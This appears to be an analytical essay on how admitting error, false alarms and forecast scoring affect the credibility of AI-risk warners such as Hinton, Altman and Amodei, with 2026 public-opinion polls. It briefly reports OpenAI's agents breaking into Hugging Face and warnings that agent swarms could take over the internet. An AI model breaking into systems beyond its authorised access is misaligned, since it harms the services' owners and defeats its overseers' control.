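Governments repeatedly revised their COVID-19 advice and forecasts in 2020, so researchers could study corrections that mattered to the whole public. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on models of the epidemic with more than 6,000 Americans. Messages that stressed the worst projections and left out the uncertainty raised support for using the models in policy by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). But when projections later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. In *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020), Kriner says such messages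 can rally the public in the short term but do harm in the long run.

Confidence gains a warner support now but makes any later correction more damaging. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) measured how drawing attention to changes in scientific advice or findings affects people's views of scientists. The 300 participants in Canada and the United States read four short passages about the pandemic, which stressed either that the advice or findings had stayed the same or that they had changed. One passage about change, for example, recalled that officials had advised against masks before recommending them. On seven-point scales, participants who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness. Canadians who read about changes were also less willing to install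 a contact-tracing app, though Americans were not.

Those passages did not explain why the advice had changed. In a second study of 1,399 people, some participants first read a short message that said advice changes because scientific knowledge improves and asked them to imagine being a public health official. Among these participants, reminders of changed advice no longer did any harm. Warners might gain the same protection by saying in advance what evidence would change their forecasts.

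The main evidence that admitting error can reduce trust comes from research on politicians. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found in survey experiments that American voters think less of candidates who have switched positions, partly because they doubt the candidates' character. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey (2020) showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of coronavirus deaths, and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Those who read the reminder revised their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. But Gretton and colleagues note that people may have reacted to how wrong Trump's first position was, rather than to the change itself.

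Politicians who change position can limit the loss of support by explaining why. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had Americans judge a president who threatened to use force and then backed down. The president lost much less support after saying that new information had made backing down the right decision. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2025 that people of differing political views rated politicians who admitted being wrong as warmer and more competent than those who refused.

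People have good reason to judge a politician's change of position differently from a scientist's correction. A political position is partly a promise, and a politician who abandons it for convenience may break the next promise too. A scientist who corrects a finding usually hasn't broken a promise. Public figures who warn about technology risks make forecasts, as scientists do, and call for policies, as politicians do.

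### The kind of error and the kind of audience

Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) tested whether people should apologise for dishonesty as they would for incompetence. Participants watched a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client, either because she did not know the rules or because she broke them on purpose. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty.

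Apologies may repair trust better after mistakes than after deceit because a competent person can make a mistake, and apologizing suggests that they have learned from it. A single confirmed lie shows that someone is willing to deceive, and an apology confirms the lie. This gives dishonest people a reason to lie again by denying what they did, but Kim and colleagues found that denial worked badly when evidence of guilt later appeared. Saying "I was wrong" should therefore help a warner who misjudged the evidence more than one who concealed it.

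Hostile audiences are harder to study because most of these experiments use invented speakers, whom nobody yet dislikes. Bromme's slides describe a Swedish analysis of 359 news items about scientific misconduct from 2002 to 2013, which found no link between the amount of coverage and public trust in science. But Bromme thinks that on politically disputed subjects even an allegation can do damage, as it did after someone hacked and published climate researchers' emails in 2009. Political views also affect how much humility people see. In Koetke and colleagues' first study, liberals rated scientists' intellectual humility at 3.74 out of 5 and conservatives rated it at 3.15. An opponent can therefore quote a warner's admission as proof of unreliability without giving any credit for making it.

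None of these experiments tested an admission by a founder who warns about AI, so their results can only suggest how audiences respond to Hinton, Altman and Amodei.

### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Radiologists did not become redundant. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

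This was a public error of judgement, and nobody seriously accuses Hinton of lying about it, so admitting it should have helped him more than defending it would have. But he admitted it only in part, and the experiments mostly compare full admissions with refusals. Sympathetic readers will accept his distinction between reading images and doing a radiologist's whole job as a careful one, but sceptics will take it as an excuse.

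The error should lower a listener's confidence in some of Hinton's claims more than in others. He overestimated how soon hospitals could do without radiologists, partly because he treated one task as the whole job. That is a reason to be cautious about his predictions of how quickly AI will change society. The error has less bearing on his claim that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves, which does not depend on hospital staffing. It is also only one failed forecast in a long career, and his early confidence in neural networks, which many colleagues did not share, proved justified.

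### Altman on regulation

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Asked about the idea at the TED conference in April 2025, he said he had learned more about how government works and no longer thought it was the right proposal. The following month he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026 he was promising to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI and agreeing that the industry should slow down.

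These are changes of position, so the research on politicians is the better guide. It suggests that Altman should lose some credibility for switching, but less if he gives a convincing reason. He gave one in 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in by his own company's agents supplied another in 2026. Anyone who held the same position from 2023 to 2026 would have had to ignore a good deal of evidence. But a reason that fits the evidence can also fit the company's interests, and people who already suspect a commercial motive will probably attribute the change to that.

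Doubts about Sam Altman's honesty make the benign explanation for his admissions of error harder to accept. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him within days after most employees threatened to leave. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that colleagues doubted his candour. Kim and colleagues' results imply that people who share those doubts will take an admission of error as confirming them, while people who reject them will see a chief executive who learns. Former colleagues can know things about his honesty that the public cannot, although several people who left OpenAI now run competing companies.

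The doubts about Altman's candour have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. They mainly reduce the value of claims that only he can vouch for, such as what OpenAI's internal tests have found. If outside evaluators get the access he promised, listeners will have less need to rely on his word.

### Amodei on the industry's silence

In September 2026, Amodei went beyond a change of opinion and said that the AI industry had deceived people for too long by hiding real risks, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval. He added that many companies had tried to present AI only in a positive light, and that the way forward began with telling the truth.

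That is a confession of dishonesty, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is the most damaging kind, but Amodei made it on behalf of an industry. Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as the company that takes the risks seriously, so listeners could easily conclude that he was accusing his competitors. He would then be more like the outside expert in the blog experiment, whose criticism lowered the blogger's standing, than the blogger who admitted a problem. He would gain little credit for humility, though he might gain some for candour.

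The record supports only part of the accusation. Zuckerberg and Huang did play down the danger for years, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei himself publicly disclosed the most extreme risk when they signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. If they hid something, it was more likely detail, such as what their own tests had shown or how often launch dates took priority over safety work.

Kreps and Kriner's experiments suggest that a chief executive who accuses his own industry of deceit might still move people, partly because few expect it. A quotation in which New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, disparaged virus models cut support for using them by 13%, while criticism from Republicans, which people expected, had no such effect. People who know Anthropic's history will be less surprised by the accusation, so it will probably impress them less.

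Altenmüller and colleagues' results suggest that audiences will care more about what Amodei does next than about what he regrets. His offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators resembles Dr. Romberg's promise to adopt reforms, and participants rewarded Romberg for the promise alone. Listeners should be slower to reward a promise alone, because making one is easier than keeping it. Amodei could also have given stronger evidence of candour by naming a particular risk that Anthropic had been slow to disclose, if there was one, because that admission would have hurt his own company.

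## What happens to credibility when the predicted harm does not come?

Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he said they would obviously become redundant, and they did not. Most people who warn about a technology claim only that a harm is possible or fairly likely. Such a claim can be sound even if the harm never comes, but critics still tend to count it as a failure.

### Why a good warning often comes to nothing

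A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss the harm would cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harm that would cost 100, and people can prevent it by spending 2. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so they should spend the 2. If they heed twenty such warnings, they spend 40 and on average avoid one loss of 100. Heeding the other nineteen warnings was still right, even though nothing would have happened in those cases.

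In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply what meteorologists call cost-loss analysis to Aesop's fable. By their estimate, the villagers lose $60 of working time each time they run up the hill, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers lost patience after two or three false alarms. Aesop's boy was lying, as the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out, whereas people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who honestly warns of harm that doesn't come.

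If false alarms make people stop responding, a forecaster may do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith modelled a case in which the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues it, so that warnings issued at 10% move only 10% of people. When precautions are cheap, the best threshold for warning is then about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, warning less often saves less than 5% in their model. Disasters caused by new technology probably fit this description, so a person who keeps quiet to protect their credibility may gain little.

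Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much trust a warner should lose when the predicted harm does not come. Suppose a listener thinks a warner who says "5%" is equally likely to be accurate or to be an alarmist who says 5% when the real risk is 0.5%. If no harm follows one warning, the chance that the warner is accurate falls only from 50% to 49%, because harm was unlikely in either case. After twenty such warnings without harm, it is 28%. A warner who says "90%" loses much more trust. If the alternative is an alarmist who says 90% when the real risk is 10%, a single warning without harm cuts the chance that the warner is accurate from 50% to 10%.

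The online essay *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* has the same moral, that many false alarms will come before an improbable catastrophe. One reader objected that villagers would understandably ignore a boy who shouts at every 5% suspicion, just as everyone ignores car alarms. Whether they should ignore him depends on how bad a wolf attack would be compared with getting out of bed. At a 5% chance of a wolf, they should get up every time if an attack would be 50 times as bad as getting up, but not if it would be only 10 times as bad.

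### What repeated false alarms do

In the classic laboratory experiments, published as *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers to expect an electric shock. In one experiment, the warning had three stages over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first stage began. After a false alarm, volunteers reacted less strongly to the next alarm. Breznitz called this the false alarm effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested 138 students with alarms that were sometimes false, and about 90% of them left some alarms unanswered.

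The best data from outside the laboratory come from tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. How early the warnings came had an effect of about the same size.

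Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a severe storm how they had responded to the warning, which casualty figures do not show. In counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took some protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents did not seem to know their county's record. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas over half of all warnings were false. It is hard to see how a record that people do not perceive could change their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. They add that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no effect.

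*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, also found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who take tornadoes seriously also pay more attention to the warnings.

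A controlled experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found a moderate cry wolf effect. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 students played the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students got advice from a computer. At the sensible setting, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. With nine more false alarms (38 of 56, or 68%), students trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and earned less. Reducing false alarms slightly below the sensible level made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing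 false alarms did.

### From tornadoes to new technologies

We can infer very little from the size of the tornado effects about how much credibility Dario Amodei would lose if the harm he warns about did not come. A weather service issues the same kind of warning many times, residents learn within hours whether it came true, and sheltering takes a few minutes. A person who warns about AI usually makes one claim, with a distant date or none, and asks for something expensive. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and finds that explaining a false alarm helps.

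Earlier false alarms could still reduce the credibility of a technology warning made only once, if audiences group different warners together. Someone who remembers predictions of mass famine and of computers failing at the millennium may treat Amodei's warning as the third false alarm, although he made neither of the earlier predictions. None of the weather studies tested whether one forecaster's mistake reduces trust in another.

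The value of stating a probability is more likely to carry over to technology warnings, since the reason for it is not specific to weather. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment in which players chose whether to take a precaution. Flat recommendations worked less well than probabilities because their false certainty made them more prone to the cry-wolf effect. People also differ in what they mean by a false alarm. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few people in this second group suspected lies. The second group would probably treat a decade without the predicted harm as evidence against an AI researcher's honesty as well as their judgement.

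### When nobody can tell whether the warning worked

Sometimes people prevent the predicted harm by heeding the warning. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, described a "worldwide collective crisis". Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee listed faults such as late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite. It estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem and judged the spending necessary.

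There is good evidence that the Y2K danger was real. The faults that slipped through were the kind programmers had been repairing for years. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under the United Nations, credited millions of officials, managers and technicians with averting significant disruption to everyday life.

The best evidence that people exaggerated the danger is that countries much less prepared than the United States also had few problems, a result the Senate committee called "somewhat surprising". Some fears had also faded before the date arrived. In early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests later that year found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

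The committee gave several explanations for why so little Y2K trouble was reported overseas. Officials in Washington knew little about how much other countries depended on computers. Countries that started late could copy repairs that others had already developed, and many did so in the last two months of 1999. Others set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, added that the press had underreported trouble overseas because people were embarrassed to admit it, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

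Bennett's committee and the UN centre were judging their own work, and few others attempted an assessment. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, published in 2009, put worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion and complained that nobody had seriously investigated whether the money was well spent. By Slate's account, people who had worried about the fault "slouched away in shame". They lost standing although nobody had established that they were wrong. Most likely, large systems needed the repairs and some of the alarm about chips was excessive.

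To tell an averted harm from a false alarm, an investigator needs evidence beyond the absence of harm, such as the faults that repairers found or what happened to people who took no precautions. That evidence may be scarce for AI. If companies slow down and no swarm of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei and his critics can both say that events proved them right.

Estimates of how many past alarms were false vary widely, in large part because researchers differ on what counts as a real danger. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) reviewed 88 cases that other writers had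 called needless regulation and accepted only four (5%) as false alarms. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real.

### Four earlier warnings

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, began his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed millions, not hundreds of millions. His warning probably did not prevent the other deaths he predicted, because high-yield wheat, which did a great deal to feed India, was already spreading there when the book came out. Ehrlich had doubted that India could become self-sufficient in food.

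In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 all five had fallen in price after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon's admirers have cited the bet as proof that predictions of catastrophe are wrong. But the bet covered metal prices over a single decade, not famine. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of the time. In 1990 Ehrlich also shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology, but many economists treated him as a cautionary tale. He conceded little, and wrote in 2009 that the book's most serious flaw was perhaps that it had been too optimistic.

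Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired* is the closest early parallel to today's founders' warnings, because Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Few people could accuse him of advertising, since Sun sold none of those things, although he worried that his own software might help others build them. Joy put no probability on disaster and looked ahead to about 2030, so his warning has not yet been proved right or wrong. He kept his standing as a technologist and later became a venture capitalist, but took little further part in the debate.

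One of the dangers Joy described came from Eric Drexler, an engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous. Drexler had imagined tiny machines that copy themselves and consume all life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo". In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, accused him of scaring children with machines that could not exist. The next year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a scientific journal that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines and that anyone was unlikely to make a runaway one by accident. They considered deliberate misuse, such as new weapons, more pressing. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The experiments on admitting error support revising a warning as he did, but the public went on associating him with the original scenario.

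In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and released only a small version, citing the risk of malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It added that it was not sure the decision was right. Headline writers shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and some AI researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

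Critics have cited OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 as an early case of hype ever since, and the criticism also applies to Amodei, who was one of GPT-2's authors. The delay did little harm because the program had few practical uses. The forecast of misuse was early. In 2024 OpenAI reported that propagandists linked to Russia, China and Iran had been using its much more capable later models.

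Ehrlich lost the most credibility when his prediction failed because he had given a date and a number and expressed no doubt. Joy gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody could show that he was wrong. Judging people only by their visible failures therefore rewards vague warnings.

### How to score a record

Forecasters have a better method, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecast's score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. The last column of the table gives the average score of someone who assigns the same probability to each of twenty possible harms, one of which occurs.

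| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the harm comes | Average over the twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

If the true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or understating the risk makes the expected score worse.

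The Brier score is poor at identifying people who underestimate rare harms. Someone who always says 0% scores almost as well as someone who correctly says 5%, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 300 forecasts. Some forecasters prefer a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

Neither score works for forecasts of human extinction, because someone must survive to calculate it. If people are still here in 2036, Evan Hubinger's forecast of over 10% will score worse than 0.01, and a forecast of 0% will score a perfect 0. The lowest forecast will get the best score whenever one can be calculated, however reckless that forecast was.

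Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that events cannot test the prediction that AI will destroy the world. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human jobs, and they open by noting that critics accuse them of helping to cause that destruction. One reader replied that it is unfair to accept only observed events as evidence. The paper is right about the final forecast, but the argument for that forecast rests on earlier claims about how fast AI will improve and how companies will behave, which events can test.

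In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole, so his score depends on which he meant. His September 2026 warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet will be hard to score, because it would still be correct if a swarm were able to do so but did not. Hinton gave no percentage when he said it was "obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. If he meant 95%, his Brier score was 0.9025, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

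Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI, published an essay in August 2021 that described the next five years of AI year by year. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw training runs that cost $100 million and American controls on exports of AI chips. He attached few probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the essay, but readers can check it line by line. The essay is good evidence that he understands how quickly AI advances, but nobody yet has a track record of predicting whether people could control a superintelligence.

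## Do warnings from prominent people change what the public notices and believes?

Few people check a warner's forecasts line by line, as readers can check Daniel Kokotajlo's. Opinion polls are the main record of what everyone else thinks of the warnings, and the 2026 polls look contradictory. Most Americans said they feared that AI could threaten humanity, as several heads of AI companies had warned, but most also said they did not trust the heads of AI companies.

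### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% trusted them a lot. At least 47% of US adults must therefore have been both concerned about the threat and distrustful of these leaders (73 + 74 − 100 = 47).

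Distrust of AI leaders was already high before the September warnings. In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine leading figures in AI to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each of the nine, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. In May, the consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient had surveyed 1,566 registered voters. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings, the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. The table shows both polls' results alongside what four of the leaders had said about catastrophe.

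| Leader | On the risk of catastrophe | Distrusted by people aged 18–34 | Net rating among voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Has warned of it | 75% | −33 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Has warned of it, less consistently | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Has played it down | about 70% | −66 |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Had played it down | 65% | −3 |

Warning about AI does not seem to have made anyone much more or less trusted. Elon Musk, who warns about it, and Jensen Huang, who calls doomsday scenarios unfounded, both stood at about 70% in the CNBC poll. Nadella probably leads more because voters know Microsoft for its office software than because of anything he has said about danger.

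The CNBC figures may overstate how many people actively distrust a given leader. For the leaders whose trust figures TechSpot lists, such as Amodei (24%) and Karp (19%), the shares who trusted and distrusted them add up to about 100%. Respondents apparently could not answer that they had never heard of the person, though many probably hadn't. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a study of 1,087 adults in March and April, most people knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

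Pollsters also ask about different kinds of trust. CNBC asked about trust to act responsibly on AI. On 13 November the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies "in general". Neither question is about whether a leader is right that AI is dangerous, and a person could reasonably answer that differently.

Slingshot came closest to separating belief in a warning from trust in the person who gives it. Its researchers recorded spoken answers to open questions. They quoted Musk's statement that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risk. Most did not, although the warning made an impression on many of them. Several pointed out, unprompted, that Musk was building the thing he warned about, while a sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited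 than most to manage it. Accepting Musk's warning is compatible with not wanting him in charge.

### Whether people believe leaders they distrust

One explanation of the polls is that listeners usually don't discount claims that go against the speaker's own interests. They might therefore believe a founder who calls his product dangerous, even if they doubt everything else he says.

In a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's survey, only 24% trusted the leaders at all. Together, these results imply that roughly a quarter of Americans or more thought the leaders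 were sincere but did not trust them. This estimate is rough because the surveys had different respondents and wording, but it suggests that people can judge a statement separately from the person who makes it.

It is harder to tell whether the admission persuaded anyone. People who already fear AI have a reason to think a leader is sincere when he says he fears it too, just as Hovland and Weiss's students thought an article was better supported when they already agreed with it. The poll results would therefore look much the same if the warnings had changed no minds.

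Distrust may itself cause fear, since people who think AI companies are careless or greedy have good reason to worry about what they build. In Quinnipiac's survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Amodei has also pointed to distrust. In August he wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). The article also cites Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, who argues that Americans are resisting the industry's plans for AI largely because of their experience with social media.

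If distrust were the main cause, fear should rise and fall with it. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually from 2023 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels (Gallup, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 in which the share of people worried about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because trust moved by only a few points and some of the polls on losing control come from other countries.

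Fear of the technology can also lower trust in the people who make it. Walter and colleagues found that Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33 out of 5, on whether their work has unintended consequences, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general. Part of the public's low opinion of AI scientists is therefore fear of what AI will do. YouGov found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, and TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that the share was 34% among people who use AI daily and 76% among those who never do. Using AI may make people like the companies more, but people who dislike the companies may also refuse to use AI.

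### Whether the fear came first

The third explanation, that the public was already afraid before the warnings of September 2026, has the most evidence. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it would probably escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In Reuters/Ipsos polling, about 62% of voters said in October 2026 that AI could get out of control, much the same share as in August 2025.

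More general worry about AI had been growing for years. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in a study reported in August 2026, a few weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic (Euronews, 2026).

Other measures barely changed over the period of the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, little different from its March survey. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society. The figure was 36% in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same margin,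 the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Even the top of that range would be a rise of about 7 points, which is modest for a month in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Comparing polls from different firms gives the misleading impression that public worry about AI has surged. In October 2025, 53% thought that AI would probably destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and two weeks later 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned. But the three firms asked different questions. People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, and a "moderate" risk can be well below an even chance. Measuring a change requires asking the same question at both dates.

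Even polls that repeat identical questions cannot show what caused or prevented a change in opinion. Americans interviewed in 2025 had already heard two years of warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman and others, so their answers don't show what people would think if nobody prominent had spoken. Pew's 2021 figure predates those warnings, but it also predates ChatGPT, AI-generated fakes and arguments about data centres, any of which could have raised concern. The September 2026 warnings came less than two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a poll cannot separate the effect of Amodei's essay from the effect of the break-in it discussed.

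Comparing people who followed the news with people who did not would not show whether warnings change beliefs, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. An unchanged average would not prove that nobody reacted either, because some people may have become more afraid while others dismissed the subject as marketing. People can also agree with a pollster without thinking much about it afterwards. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks how the belief that AI may destroy humanity affects the people who hold it.

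### What people noticed

Public attention changed far more than belief after Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that figure with the views for two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products", had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about 1 million views in 48 hours. A view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen, but that limitation applies to all three posts.

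People also sought out information. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, says that views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page. Nate Soares co-wrote a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, and his publisher told him it had sold more copies that Wednesday than in a usual week. Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools each grew by more than 500%.

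A rise of 5,000% means about 51 times as many searches, which can still be a small number if there were few to begin with, as there certainly were here. Trippenbach and colleagues found in search data from the years after ChatGPT's release that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter of March 2023 and the Center for AI Safety's statement that May. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

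The 2023 warnings attracted some coverage, but it faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published six months before Coxon resigned, reports that more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and that public discussion then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

The speakers' standing cannot explain the difference between 2023 and 2026, since Hinton was already famous in his field when he left Google and almost nobody had heard of Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes much of it to timing. Opposition to data centres had grown from about a third of the public to a majority around February and March 2026, so by September many people were already angry with the industry. Coxon also had public support that earlier leavers lacked, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and other safety researchers,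 including Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". Celebrities with no expertise then spread the story. Jimmy Kimmel discussed it on his television show, and the actor Matt Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow also commented.

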